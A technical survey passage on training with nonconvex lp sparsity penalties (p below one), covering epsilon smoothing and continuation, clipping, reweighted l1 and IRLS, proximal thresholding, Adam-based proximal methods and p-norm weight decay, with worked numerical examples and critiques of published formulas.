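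Cheng and colleagues list one penalty weight λ per task: 0.001 for filling in missing pixels, 0.01 for removing noise and 100 for 3D shapes. If they kept those weights while varying p, then going from p = 1 to p = 0.01 also cut the pull on a component with vectors of length one by a factor of 100. Part of the improvement could then come from a weaker penalty. In their plot of component weights for one 3D shape, a few components hold most of the weight, so the penalty (or something else in the training) still produced sparsity. Comparing powers at equal λp, or retuning λ for each p, would separate the effect of the power from the effect of a weaker penalty. They trained with Adam throughout, so the comparison of powers doesn't test whether Adam made small p work.

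### Lowering epsilon during training

A large ε lets entries leave zero but approximates the lp penalty badly, and a small ε does the reverse. Continuation starts with a large ε and lowers it as training proceeds.

The earlier example, ½(w − 10)^2 + |w|^0.5, shows its benefit. A tiny barrier separates zero from the best value, 9.84, and the data slope at zero has size 10. With the root form and ε = 0.001, the penalty's slope peaks at 9.8, so the barrier is gone and gradient descent from zero reaches the minimum near 9.84. With ε = 0.0001, the penalty's slope peaks at 31, and the weight stops at about 0.00002. Starting at the larger ε and then lowering it brings the weight to 9.84 and keeps it there, because the barrier reappears only near zero. The shifted form needs a larger starting ε here, above 0.0025.

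Continuation doesn't always find the sparsest solution. In the earlier example with the equations 2a + b + c = 1 and a + b + 2c = 1, the sparsest solution is (0, 1, 0). While ε is large, the root form acts as a squared penalty and selects (0.27, 0.18, 0.27), where the middle entry is the smallest even though it is the only one the sparsest solution uses. As ε falls, the penalty pulls hardest, relative to size, on that entry. If each stage follows the minimum from the previous one, the run ends at (1/3, 0, 1/3) for every p below one. Starting from p = 1 and lowering p also fails, because the l1 penalty already selects (1/3, 0, 1/3). Continuation therefore favors entries that are large under the squared or l1 penalty, and these can be the wrong entries when variables are correlated.

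The simplest schedule multiplies ε by a constant factor after each round. *Templates for Convex Cone Problems with Applications to Sparse Signal Recovery* (2010) lists this as standard continuation for convex problems, where each round is solved before the next begins. In compressed sensing, a common version starts at ε = 1 and divides it by ten whenever the solution has nearly stopped changing. Chen's rule is stricter and lowers ε only when the norm of the smoothed objective's gradient is below a fixed multiple of ε. This ties the accuracy of each round to the current ε and keeps ε from shrinking before the weights have adjusted to its current value.

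Network training rarely runs each round to convergence, so the schedule usually follows the step count. The learning rate then needs a matching schedule. At p = 0.5, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the root form's maximum stable learning rate by a factor of 32. Without a matching schedule, a run that began smoothly can start to jump halfway through. If the schedule lowers p instead, the penalty weakens at a fixed λ. Keeping λp constant prevents most of this weakening for penalized values near one.

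### What the convergence theory covers

Chen proves that if a smoothing method follows this rule for ε and checks at each step that the objective falls, every limit point of its iterates satisfies a scaled stationarity condition. The condition requires the product of each entry and the objective's total slope in that entry to be zero. The data and penalty slopes must therefore cancel at every nonzero entry, while zero entries meet the condition automatically. Because the all-zero vector satisfies the condition for any data, the theorem doesn't show that a method has found a good support.

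*Smoothing SQP Algorithm for Non-Lipschitz Optimization with Complexity Analysis* (Bian and Chen, 2012) gives an algorithm that needs at most on the order of 1/δ^2 steps to satisfy the scaled condition within δ, so one more decimal place of accuracy can take a hundred times as many steps. The algorithm avoids the learning-rate limit by giving each entry its own step size. With λ = 1, p = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, entries within 2ε of zero get a step size of at most 0.000008, while an entry near 1 can have one up to 0.09 if the data term's curvature is small. The least-squares version needs exact gradients and a bound on the data term's curvature, and neither is usually available in network training.

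Chen tested the algorithm with p = 0.5 on a small regression that predicts a measurement for prostate cancer patients from eight clinical variables. The smoothing parameter started at 10 and shrank by 1% at a time to 0.0001, in about 1,150 reductions. Raising λ slightly, from 7.734 to 7.78, reduced the number of variables in the solution from four to three. The fourth coefficient went from 0.0755 to zero, as one would expect from a penalty that rules out very small nonzero values. The prediction error was 0.429 with four variables and 0.426 with three, compared with 0.479 for the LASSO, but a test set of 30 patients is too small to rank the methods.

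Some results are stronger but hold under narrower conditions. Chen, Niu and Yuan (2013), in *Optimality Conditions and a Smoothing Trust Region Newton Method for Nonlipschitz Optimization*, give a method whose limit points also satisfy the curvature condition that keeps nonzero entries above a minimum size. Lu shows that ε need not go to zero in certain reweighted l1 methods, because any fixed value below a computable threshold leads to stationary points of the original lp problem. Peng, Kümmerle and Vidal (2022) prove very fast convergence to the global minimum for p below one, but only for regression with an lp loss and from a starting point close to that minimum.

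### Clipping the penalty

Clipping keeps |x|^p above a cutoff u and replaces it below. Xu and colleagues analyze two versions. Constant clipping charges u^p for every value below u. The penalty then has no slope there, so it pushes an entry down to about u and no further. In l1 clipping, the penalty below u is the straight line that touches |x|^p at u, which is p · u^(p−1) · |x| + (1 − p) · u^p. (Their formula takes the larger of |x|^p and this line. Read literally, that gives the line everywhere, since |x|^p never rises above its tangent, but their error bound requires the line to stop at u.)

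Limiting the size of each entry's penalty gradient to G produces the same gradients as l1 clipping with a cutoff u at which p · u^(p−1) = G.

Xu and colleagues prove that if clipping changes a penalty over d entries only slightly, the clipped penalty's gradient must be longer than √d at some point. For constant clipping, this holds when the largest difference between the clipped and original penalties is at most d/(2e), or about 0.18 per entry, where e is about 2.718. For l1 clipping, it holds when the largest difference is at most 1/(ce) in total, where c is a constant of at least 1 and p is below 1 − 1/(cd).

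A gradient bound of √d means a slope of at most 1 in each entry, which requires the cutoff u to be at least p^(1/(1−p)). At p = 0.5 that is 0.25, which is large for most network weights. The error is largest at zero, where the penalty per entry at this cutoff is 0.5 with constant clipping and 0.25 with l1 clipping, instead of 0.

How much this rules out depends on three assumptions. First, the slope limit of 1 applies before multiplication by λ. With λ = 0.001, a training run could tolerate far steeper slopes. At u = 0.001 and p = 0.5, the slope reaches 15.8, which λ reduces to 0.016, and l1 clipping's error is only 0.016 per entry. Second, the error adds up over all entries in the worst case. For l1 clipping with c = 1 and a million entries, any total error above 0.37 is too large under the theorem. That is less than one millionth per entry, although the penalty can be in the millions. Third,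 all of the error counts, but part of it is harmless because adding the same constant to every entry's cost doesn't move the minimum.

However, a constant shift can at best halve the error, and the trade-off applies to every penalty with a limited slope, including smoothed ones. Between 0 and 0.25, |x|^0.5 rises by 0.5, but a function with slope at most 1 can rise by only 0.25, so it must differ from |x|^0.5 by at least 0.125 at one end. Xu and colleagues address this with ReWA, which keeps the penalty's form but trains a root of each weight instead of the weight itself.

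For a general slope limit G, the same argument gives an error of at least ½(1 − p)(p/G)^(p/(1−p)). Halving this minimum error requires doubling G at p = 0.5 and multiplying it by 512 at p = 0.1. At very low powers, therefore, neither smoothing nor clipping can stay close to the lp penalty while keeping slopes small enough for gradient training.

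## Reweighting schemes

Smoothing keeps the gradient finite, but gradient descent then needs a very small learning rate to settle near zero. Reweighting replaces the nonconvex penalty with a weighted l1 or weighted squared penalty, solves that simpler problem, recomputes the weights from the solution, and repeats. Smaller entries get larger weights, so the weighted penalty approximates an lp penalty with p below one.

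### The tangent bound

For p below one, the graph of (u + ε)^p over u ≥ 0 is concave. It bends downward, so it never rises above any of its tangents. Taking the tangent at the current size |y| of an entry and setting u = |x| gives

(|x| + ε)^p ≤ w·|x| + constant, with w = p(|y| + ε)^(p−1).

The weight w is the penalty's slope at y, and the constant doesn't affect where the minimum lies. The squared version uses the same argument with u = x^2. The function (u + ε^2)^(p/2) is also concave, so

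(x^2 + ε^2)^(p/2) ≤ ½w·x^2 + constant, with w = p(y^2 + ε^2)^(p/2−1).

For p = 0.5, y = 0.25 and ε = 0, the bounds on |x|^0.5 are |x| + 0.25 and 2x^2 + 0.375. Both equal the penalty at x = 0.25. At x = 1, where the penalty is 1, they are 1.25 and 2.375. The quadratic bound is looser, but with a least-squares data term, each round is a linear system that can be solved directly.

Let F be the data loss plus the smoothed penalty, and let Q be the same objective with the bound in place of the penalty. Since Q is never below F and equals it at the old solution, minimising Q gives

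F(new) ≤ Q(new) ≤ Q(old) = F(old).

No round can therefore raise the objective. This holds even if each round is solved only partially, as long as Q does not rise. It also holds if ε is lowered between rounds, because a smaller ε lowers the smoothed penalty everywhere. This does not guarantee a global minimum. *Randomized flexible Krylov methods for ℓ_p regularization* (2025) reports that, with a fixed ε, the squared version converges to a stationary point of the smoothed problem, which is certain to be the minimiser only for p ≥ 1.

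### Reweighted l1

The algorithm of Candès and colleagues starts with every weight equal to 1, so its first round is ordinary l1 minimization. It then sets each weight to 1/(|x_i| + ε), the slope of their log penalty, and solves again. An lp version uses the weights p(|x_i| + ε)^(p−1) instead.

In one example, the signal has 512 entries, 130 of them nonzero, and there are 256 measurements. The l1 solution misses 15 of the nonzero entries and assigns nonzero values to 141 entries that should be zero. One reweighting reduces these errors to 6 and 132, and a second recovers the signal exactly. In repeated trials with 256 unknowns and 100 measurements, four reweightings raised the number of nonzeros the method could reliably recover from about 25 to about 33. Most of the gain came in the first few rounds.

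Reweighting relies on finding the large entries first. Once these have small weights, they no longer hinder the search for smaller ones. When all the nonzero entries had the same size, reweighting helped only slightly.

Reweighting can also fail to correct a wrong start. In the earlier example with 2a + b + c = 1 and a + b + 2c = 1, the l1 solution is (1/3, 0, 1/3). Its middle entry is zero and so gets the largest weight, and every later round returns the same solution. This happens for any ε and any p below one. To select the sparsest solution, (0, 1, 0), the middle weight must be less than a third of the sum of the other two, as in (3, 1, 3).

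### Iteratively reweighted least squares

Daubechies, DeVore and colleagues (2008), in *Iteratively Re-weighted Least Squares Minimization for Sparse Recovery*, analyse the squared version for the equations Φx = y. Each round has the solution

x = DΦ^T(ΦDΦ^T)^(−1)y,

where D is a diagonal matrix of the inverse weights. A huge weight enters this formula as a tiny number, so it doesn't cause an overflow.

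With ε = 0, an entry that reaches zero has an infinite weight and stays at zero in every later round, even if it is nonzero in the true solution. An earlier convergence proof for p = 1 avoided this case by assuming a unique solution without zeros. Daubechies and colleagues show that a unique l1 solution always contains zeros, so no problem satisfies this assumption.

They therefore keep ε positive and tie it to the solution. After each round, ε becomes the smaller of its old value and the (K+1)-th largest entry divided by the number of unknowns, where K is a guess at the number of nonzeros. ε falls only as the entries outside the top K shrink. As *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) points out, K directly controls the target sparsity, so a user who wants to learn how many parts a solution needs has to check that the number found isn't just a result of the chosen K.

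For p = 1, the method provably finds a sufficiently sparse solution if Φ roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. For p < 1, the guarantee is local and applies only once the error is small compared with the smallest true nonzero. Each round then raises the error to the power 2 − p, up to a constant. In the reported experiments, some runs with p below 0.56 never came close enough. Running ten rounds at p = 1 before switching to p = 0.5 fixed this in the reported example. The result can also be checked after the run, because under a condition on Φ, if ε tends to zero, the limit is a global minimiser with at most K nonzeros.

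### The matrix version

Mohan and Fazel (2012), in *Iterative Reweighted Algorithms for Matrix Rank Minimization*, extend the squared version to rank. Each round minimises the trace of W·X^T·X, where

W = (Y^T·Y + ε^2·I)^(p/2−1)

and Y is the previous solution. Along Y's i-th right singular vector, the weight is (s_i^2 + ε^2)^(p/2−1), so directions with small singular values get the heaviest penalty. W stays constant within a round, so the software never has to differentiate singular vectors.

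They tested p = 1 and the log penalty obtained as p goes to zero on matrices with missing entries. For 500 × 500 matrices of rank 20 with 10% of the entries known, the log version recovered 8 of 10 matrices and the p = 1 version none. (The p = 1 result comes from a cheaper variant that takes one gradient step per reweighting. With the log penalty, that variant recovered all 10.)

W uses only the right singular vectors. In *Tight Majorizations and Convergence Rates of Nuclear Norm Minimization IRLS*, Kümmerle, Masak and Stöger (2026) compare these one-sided weights with harmonic-mean weights, which use both the left and right singular vectors. They prove that at p = 1, under a condition on the measurements, both reduce the error at least geometrically from any start, though the guaranteed rate worsens as the matrix grows. Near the solution, harmonic-mean weights give a convergence rate that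 doesn't depend on the matrix size, which one-sided weights can't achieve in general.

For p below one, however, Kümmerle and colleagues point out that the harmonic-mean formula is no longer an upper bound on the penalty everywhere. The method can still converge quickly near a solution, but the argument that no round raises the objective fails. Mohan and Fazel's one-sided weights still guarantee that the objective never rises.

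### How fast to lower epsilon

The one-parameter objective ½(w − 10)^2 + |w|^0.5, with its best value near 9.84, shows how a small ε freezes an entry. Each round of the squared version replaces w with 10/(1 + W), where W is the current weight. Starting from zero, the results are:

| ε | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02, 0.07, 0.34, 2.8, 9.0, 9.8 |
| 0.001 | Reaches 9.8 after more than 40 rounds |
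| 0.0001 | Stays near 0.00002 |
| 0.001 for one round, then almost zero | 0.0006, 0.0003, 0.0001, 0.00002, and on toward zero |

In the last row, ε falls before the entry has crossed the barrier near zero. Keeping ε at its initial value would have led to the right answer. In a larger model, the other entries then adjust to the missing one, and the final support can look settled even though the ε schedule determined it.

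Peng and colleagues, who apply the lp penalty to regression errors, found that a fixed ε of 10^−15 could be accurate enough at p = 1 but could fail for p below one. They also found that setting ε from the average size of all the small errors failed less often at small p than the rule of Daubechies and colleagues, which uses a single value. Kümmerle and colleagues applied the same averaging to singular values and found that it recovered the nuclear-norm solution over a wider range of problems.

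If ε shrinks on a fixed schedule, it must shrink more slowly for harder problems. Mohan and Fazel divided ε^2 by a constant after each round. For 500 × 500 matrices, a constant of 1.3 worked well at rank 2, but rank 15 needed 1.05. For matrices with a largest singular value of 1, starting at ε = 0.1 worked well, while runs that started below about 0.03 often stopped at a larger error.

For the log penalty, *Phase transition in compressed sensing using log-sum penalty and adaptive smoothing* (2026) gives a more principled lower limit on ε. In the one-parameter problem, the estimate jumps as the data change if ε is below √λ. Its algorithm updates λ during reconstruction and keeps ε just above √λ, which prevents the jumps. Convergence was fastest when ε stayed as close to this limit as possible.

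### Refreshing the weights in network training

For a network, the weighted problems have no closed-form solution, so training can only take steps toward one. If training takes one plain gradient step and then refreshes the weights, reweighting adds nothing to smoothing, because the two gradients are equal. With w held fixed, the gradient of ½w·x^2 at the current x is p · x · (x^2 + ε^2)^(p/2−1), which is also the slope of the root form (x^2 + ε^2)^(p/2).

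Mohan and Fazel note that once ε stops changing, their one-step variant is gradient descent on the smoothed Schatten-p penalty, restricted to matrices that match the known entries. Its step size is ε^(2−p), so the learning-rate limit from smoothing applies again. The variant can still save time. With the log penalty, it took 43 seconds on 1000 × 1000 matrices of rank 20 with 12% of the entries known, compared with 96 seconds for the version that solves each round more fully. But for stability, the update has to solve the weighted penalty exactly, as a proximal step does.

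The code must also treat the weights as constants. If automatic differentiation includes them, the penalty's gradient for entries well above ε is p times its intended size in the l1 form and p/2 times in the squared form. At p = 0.5, these factors are 1/2 and 1/4.

Refreshing the weights less often makes them stale. With p = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, an entry at 0.0001 gets an l1 pull of 0.5. If the entry grows to 0.1 before the next refresh, the pull stays at 0.5, although the lp penalty's pull there would be only 0.016. Stale weights therefore hold back entries that are growing into the support.

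Frequent refreshing has the opposite problem, because minibatch noise enters the weights. Suppose an entry normally sits near 0.01 and one noisy batch moves it to 0.0001. At p = 0.5 and a tiny ε, its weight rises from 5 to 50 in an l1 penalty and from 500 to 500,000 in a squared penalty. Keeping ε above the typical size of these fluctuations limits the effect. Computing the weights from a running average of the parameter should also help, though the weights will then lag somewhat behind the parameter.

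There is little evidence on which refresh interval works best. Outmezguine and Levi, whose p-norm weight decay starts from the weighted squared form, compared refreshing at every step with refreshing every 20 steps in their one-parameter example. The weight reached zero without oscillating in both cases. In their image and language networks, they tested only refreshing at every step.

### The lp path norm for ReLU networks

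Nakhleh and Nowak combine reweighted l1 with an exact shrinking step. They penalise the lp path norm, which is the sum of |v_k · w_{k,i}|^p over hidden neurons k and inputs i. Here w_{k,i} is the weight from input i to neuron k, and v_k is the neuron's output weight. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its output weight changes neither the network's function nor the path norm.

They also prove that with one input, every minimiser for p below one also minimises the l1 path norm, so sparsity doesn't require very large weights. If no more than two consecutive data points bend the curve in the same direction, every p below one gives the sparsest network. With several inputs, a minimiser has no more active neurons than there are data points, but the proof gives no efficient way to compute how small p must be for the minimiser to be the sparsest network.

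Their training algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute a threshold λp · |v_k · w_{k,i}|^(p−1) for each product from its current value.
2. Take a step on the data loss.
3. Shrink each product by its threshold, and set it to zero if it is smaller than the threshold.
4. Split the products back into incoming and outgoing weights of equal length.

The published pseudocode contains no ε, so a product that reaches zero has an infinite threshold and stays there. With p = 0.4 and λ = 0.003, any product below about 0.015 is smaller than its threshold, so a single step permanently sets it to zero unless the data step raises it far enough. The initial weights can therefore influence which neurons remain. The pseudocode also divides zero by zero when a whole neuron vanishes, and it uses λ where the learning rate should appear, so the released code is a better starting point for repeating the experiments.

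The first experiment fits six points that form a peak with a flat top, using 80 hidden neurons, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100,000 epochs. The sparsest exact fit has three neurons. Training found it only with p = 0.4, while the networks trained with p = 0.7 and p = 1 each kept one small extra neuron. Adam without a penalty and AdamW, which adds ordinary weight decay, gave far less sparse networks.

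According to the theory, the three-neuron function is the only global minimiser here for every p below one, so the extra neuron at p = 0.7 reflects a failure of the optimisation, not of the penalty. The advantage of p = 0.4 may come from how the algorithm removes small products.

The second experiment fits 10 random points in 50 dimensions with 100 hidden neurons and λ = 0.005. All three powers gave networks with at most 20 nonzero input weights, the theoretical limit, and p = 0.4 gave the sparsest. Adam and AdamW again kept many more weights, but neither is designed to produce sparse networks, so p = 1 is the fairer comparison. Both data sets are tiny, and neither experiment tests whether the algorithm works with minibatch noise or more than one hidden layer.

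## Proximal steps and decoupled decay

Smoothing and reweighting still limit the learning rate as long as training follows the penalty's gradient near zero. A proximal step never uses that gradient. It first moves a parameter along the data gradient to a proposed value z, then replaces z with the x that minimises

½(x − z)^2 + c|x|^p, where c = αλ.

Here α is the learning rate and λ is the weight of the penalty. The squared term keeps x near the proposal, while the penalty pulls x toward zero. Because the step solves this problem exactly, the infinite slope at zero causes no instability, and small proposals become exactly zero.

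A proximal step is a form of decoupled decay, which applies the penalty as a separate shrinking step after the optimiser's own step. This keeps the penalty out of the gradient that Adam averages and norm clipping rescales.

### Thresholds and the jump

At p = 1, the solution is soft thresholding, which reduces the magnitude of z by c, or returns zero if the magnitude is below c. For a penalty that counts nonzeros, the solution is hard thresholding, which leaves z unchanged if its magnitude exceeds √(2c) and otherwise returns zero.

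Powers between zero and one combine the two behaviors: they shrink what they keep, and they also jump. For positive z, a nonzero solution must make the derivative zero, so

z = x + cp·x^(p−1).

It must also be at least as good as x = 0, where the objective is ½z^2. The two are equally good when ½x^2 − xz + c·x^p = 0, or

z = x/2 + c·x^(p−1).

Setting the two expressions for z equal gives x^(2−p) = 2c(1 − p). The solution therefore leaps from 0 to

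x* = (2c(1 − p))^(1/(2−p))

as z passes the threshold z* = x*·(2 − p)/(2(1 − p)). For p = 0.5 and c = 0.1, x* is 0.1^(2/3), or about 0.215, and z* is 1.5 times that, or about 0.323. Other powers give the following values at c = 0.1:

| Power | Largest proposal set to zero | Smallest nonzero result | Result for a proposal of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.100 | No minimum | 0.900 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.157 | 0.029 | 0.909 |
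| p = 2/3 | 0.262 | 0.131 | 0.932 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.323 | 0.215 | 0.949 |
| p = 0.1 | 0.428 | 0.406 | 0.990 |
| Count of nonzeros | 0.447 | 0.447 | 1 |

The proximal step avoids the oscillation of plain gradient descent, but its jump makes it sensitive to small changes in its input. At p = 0.5, a proposed value of 0.32 becomes 0 and one of 0.33 becomes about 0.22, so minibatch noise can switch a parameter near the threshold between zero and nonzero.

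### Computing the step

Zongben Xu and co-authors derived a closed form for p = 0.5 in 2012, known as half thresholding. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *L1/2 Regularization*, state it for an objective without the factor ½. With that factor, the result for |z| above 1.5·c^(2/3) is

x = (2/3)·z·(1 + cos(2π/3 − (2/3)φ)), where φ = arccos((c/4)·(|z|/3)^(−3/2)).

For c = 0.1 and z = 0.4 this gives 0.310.

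*An improved hybrid regularization approach for extreme learning machine* (2023) prints the same formula with a threshold that is too low. At c = 0.1, it would be 0.257 instead of 0.323. A nonzero local minimum first appears at 0.257, but zero remains the better solution until 0.323. Code with the lower threshold would therefore keep values that the penalty should remove. The paper also states that the operator's outputs are never further apart than its inputs, which can't be true of a function that jumps.

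*Minimization of Transformed L1 Penalty* (2014) notes that closed forms of this kind exist only for the powers 1/2 and 2/3, where the condition for a nonzero solution reduces to a polynomial with a known root formula. For other powers, a few steps of Newton's method are enough. If |z| is larger than z*, the code solves x + cp·x^(p−1) = |z| starting from x = |z|, and then restores the sign. With p = 0.3, c = 0.1 and z = 0.4, Newton's method goes from 0.4 to 0.3367 and then to 0.3356, which is correct to four decimals. Starting from |z| matters because the equation also has a smaller root, which is a local maximum of the objective.

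### How the learning rate affects the support

With l1, an entry at zero can leave once the data slope there exceeds λ, whatever the learning rate. With p below one, the learning rate matters. A data slope of size g proposes the value αg, and the entry leaves zero only if αg exceeds z*. At p = 0.5 this requires

g > 1.5·λ^(2/3)/α^(1/3).

For λ = 1, the required slope is about 3.2 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 15 at a learning rate of 0.001.

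In the earlier example ½(w − 10)^2 + |w|^0.5, proximal steps cross the barrier next to zero if the learning rate is above about 0.0034, because a single gradient step then lands far enough from zero. Below that rate, a weight at zero stays there. As the learning rate decays during a run, it therefore becomes harder for zero entries to return, so the early part of the schedule strongly influences the final support.

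Zeng and colleagues prove that repeated half thresholding in sparse regression converges for any step size below a bound set by the measurement matrix, the same bound as for soft thresholding. The support and signs stop changing after finitely many steps. The point it converges to is a local minimum if λ is small enough relative to the smallest nonzero entry and the columns in the support are sufficiently independent. They do not guarantee a global minimum.

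The size of each step also matters when no data gradient acts. At p = 0.5, one step with c = 0.1 removes every value up to 0.323. Ten steps with c = 0.01 apply the same total penalty but remove only values up to about 0.20. With l1, both schedules remove values up to 0.1. At p = 0.5, applying the proximal step every tenth update with a tenfold c to save time therefore changes which parameters are removed.

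### Singular values

For a matrix, the proximal step for the Schatten-p penalty computes the SVD of the proposed matrix, applies the one-number rule to each singular value, and multiplies the factors back together. *Structured Policy Iteration for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2020) gives the nuclear-norm version (p = 1), where the rule is soft thresholding. Suppose c = 0.1 and the proposed matrix has singular values 1, 0.3 and 0.05. At p = 1, the step changes them to 0.9, 0.2 and 0, which reduces the rank from three to two. At p = 0.5, it changes them to 0.949, 0 and 0, which reduces the rank to one.

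Since this step comes after the data gradient is computed, the software never differentiates the SVD, so nearly equal singular values don't cause instability. Each update requires one SVD per matrix, and for a square matrix the computation grows with the cube of the width. If only a few singular values exceed the threshold, a partial SVD of only those gives the same result with less computation.

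### Adam's unequal step sizes

Adam proposes the value

z_i = w_i − α·m_i/d_i,

where m_i is a running average of the gradient and d_i is roughly the typical size of that parameter's gradients, plus a small constant. Suppose the code then applies the proximal step with c = αλ to every parameter. At a nonzero resting point, the data step α·m_i/d_i must cancel the penalty's pull αλp·|w_i|^(p−1). The data gradient therefore balances λ·d_i·p·|w_i|^(p−1), which means that the effective penalty weight is λ·d_i. Each parameter has a different penalty, and the differences depend on its gradient history.

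The remedy is to measure the squared distance in Adam's own units, by minimising

½·d_i·(x − z_i)^2 + αλ|x|^p.

This is the ordinary proximal step with c_i = αλ/d_i. Yun, Lozano and Yang (2020), in *A General Family of Stochastic Proximal Gradient Methods for Deep Learning*, build a method called ProxGen on this rule and give closed forms for powers of 1/2, 2/3 and 1 and for the count. (Their printed threshold for 2/3 omits the rescaling, so an implementation should compute it from the general formula for z*.)

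The resting points are now those of the intended objective, but the thresholds differ greatly between parameters. With p = 0.5 and α = λ = 0.001, a weight with typical gradients of 0.1 becomes zero if its proposal is below about 0.0007, while one with typical gradients of 0.0001 becomes zero below about 0.07. Weights that rarely receive a gradient therefore become zero first, even if they matter on rare inputs.

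ProxSGD, an older method that Yang and co-authors published in 2020, solves the weighted problem without the learning rate and then moves only a fraction α of the way to the solution. With α = 0.001, a weight of 0.5 with a target of zero moves to 0.4995, and repeating the step never brings it exactly to zero. Yun and colleagues compared ProxSGD with ProxGen on an l1 regression with 100 observations and 500 unknowns, 10 of them nonzero. ProxSGD produced no exact zeros from a random start and left every entry at zero from an all-zero start. ProxGen recovered the right support from both starts.

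Yun and colleagues also tested how much the weighting by d_i matters in practice. ProxQuant pulls each weight toward −1 or +1 so that a network needs only one bit per weight, but it ignores d_i in the proximal step. Including d_i reduced the classification error from 8.53% to 8.29% with 32 layers, from 7.95% to 7.68% with 44 layers and from 7.70% to 7.52% with 56 layers, but raised it from 9.35% to 9.50% with 20 layers. Apart from the 44-layer result, the changes are not much larger than the variation between runs.

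The sparsity experiments are closer to the problem of unbounded gradients. Yun and colleagues trained the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. With an l1 penalty, adding the penalty's gradient to the loss gradient converged as fast as proximal steps did. With lp penalties at p = 2/3 and p = 1/2, proximal steps converged clearly faster, and their advantage grew as p fell. Yun and colleagues attribute this to the large slope of the lp penalty at tiny weights.

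The convergence proofs do not cover such training runs. Yun and colleagues' proof allows nonconvex penalties, but it requires a learning rate of at most δ/(3L), where δ is the small constant in Adam's divisor and L bounds how fast the data gradient changes. With the usual δ of 10^−8 and L = 1, the limit is about 3 × 10^−9, while the experiments used 0.001. Their rate for a minibatch size that stays constant during training also requires that size to be proportional to the planned number of steps. *Proximal Adam algorithm for nonsmooth composite optimization and linear convergence* (Zhu and Huang, 2026) gives sharper rates with explicit constants, but only for exact gradients and convex penalties, so its theorems exclude p below one.

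### When the weighted step has no formula

Penalties that tie several parameters together lose their closed-form proximal steps under Adam. *Structured Sparsity Inducing Adaptive Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2021) shows this for the penalty on the length of a group of weights, which people use to remove entire neurons. The Schatten-p penalty also loses its closed form. The SVD rule works because rotating two matrices together leaves the squared distance between them unchanged. Adam weights each entry separately, which breaks this symmetry, so the solution no longer keeps the singular vectors of the proposal.

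One option is to solve the weighted problem approximately. *Regularized Adaptive Momentum Dual Averaging with an Efficient Inexact Subproblem Solver* (2024) does this and proves that, if the weights converge, the error in the stationarity condition still tends to zero. For a matrix, using a single d for all entries also restores the SVD rule, but gives up Adam's adaptation within the matrix.

Another approach thresholds a copy of the weights. Dinh and Xin (2018), in *Convergence of a Relaxed Variable Splitting Method for Learning Sparse Neural Networks*, train w on the data loss plus (β/2)·(w − u)^2 and obtain u by thresholding w with c = λ/β. The optimiser differentiates only this squared penalty and the data loss. While u is zero, the penalty is ordinary weight decay on w, so its gradient stays bounded. At p = 0.5, the magnitude of that gradient never exceeds 1.5·λ^(2/3)·β^(1/3).

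Only the copy u contains exact zeros, so w and u are different networks. Reported sparsity is measured on u, and the accuracy reported with it should be too. Dinh and Xin found that w and u had very similar losses on deep networks. Their proof covers l1, the count of nonzero weights, and a log-like penalty, for a small one-layer network with random Gaussian inputs. They did not test penalties that use powers between zero and one.

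### p-norm weight decay

Outmezguine and Levi's p-norm weight decay, or pWD, needs no thresholds and no root-finding. They write the penalty as (λ/p)·Σ|w_i|^p and introduce an auxiliary variable s_i > 0 for each weight, using the identity

(1/p)·|w|^p = minimum over s of ½·[s·w^2 + ((2 − p)/p)·s^(p/(p−2))].

The best s is |w|^(p−2), which is the weight from iteratively reweighted least squares without ε. Outmezguine and Levi prove that adding s changes neither the local nor the global minima.

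Each training step first sets s from the current weight. With s fixed, the penalty is an ordinary squared penalty, whose proximal step is division by 1 + αλs. The full update is therefore

w ← (w − α·δw) / (1 + αλ|w|^(p−2)),

where δw is the gradient, or the step direction that Adam computes from the data loss alone. An equivalent form multiplies the proposal by |w|^(2−p)/(|w|^(2−p) + αλ), which is safe to evaluate at w = 0.

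The division makes the step stable. Ordinary decoupled decay would multiply the weight by 1 − αλ|w|^(p−2), which tends to minus infinity as w approaches 0. With p = 0.6, λ = 1, α = 0.1 and w = 0.01, that factor is about −62, and the weight becomes −0.62. With pWD, the factor is about 1/64, and the weight becomes 0.00016. Because the pWD factor always lies between 0 and 1, the shrinking step cannot change a weight's sign. Outmezguine and Levi prove that the original lp objective never rises under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of at most 1/L, but their proof doesn't cover Adam.

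Adam changes the objective, as does a proximal step that ignores d_i. At a resting point, Adam's rescaled gradient balances the penalty, so the effective penalty weight on each parameter is λ·d_i. A λ tuned for pWD with Adam is therefore a poor guide to the right λ for plain gradient descent or ProxGen. The published PyTorch code also differs from the formula by multiplying αλ by an extra factor of p, which corresponds to a penalty of λ·Σ|w_i|^p. At p = 0.5, a λ taken from the formula has half the intended effect in the code.

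### How it differs from an exact proximal step

The exact step solves the lp problem itself, while pWD solves a quadratic approximation built from the old weight. The reweighted l1 step that Nakhleh and Nowak use builds a linear approximation instead. With p = 0.5, c = 0.1 and no data gradient, one step of each gives:

| Current weight | Exact proximal step | Reweighted l1 step | pWD | Plain gradient step |
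|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.423 | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.429 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.230 | 0.209 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.039 | −0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | −0.49 |

The three stable methods nearly agree on large weights but differ on small ones, which determine the support. Under pWD, a weight of 0.3 that receives no data gradient shrinks to 0.23, 0.16, 0.09, 0.03, 0.003 and then 0.000009. After eight steps it is below 10^−13, so the exact threshold for counting a weight as zero hardly matters.

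A weight that starts at exactly zero stays there under pWD, because its factor is 0/(0 + αλ) = 0 and the update discards any data step, however large. This holds for every p below two, including l1, even though the l1 objective would allow the weight to become nonzero. For p between one and two, even a tiny nonzero weight grows if the data steps push it away from zero. For p below one, weights close to zero also shrink back to it.

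In the example ½(w − 10)^2 + |w|^0.5, a weight that starts below about 0.0025 shrinks to zero under pWD, while one that starts above it rises to the best value, 9.84. This threshold is the location of the barrier and hardly depends on the learning rate. Exact proximal steps with a learning rate of 0.1 would reach 9.84 even from zero.

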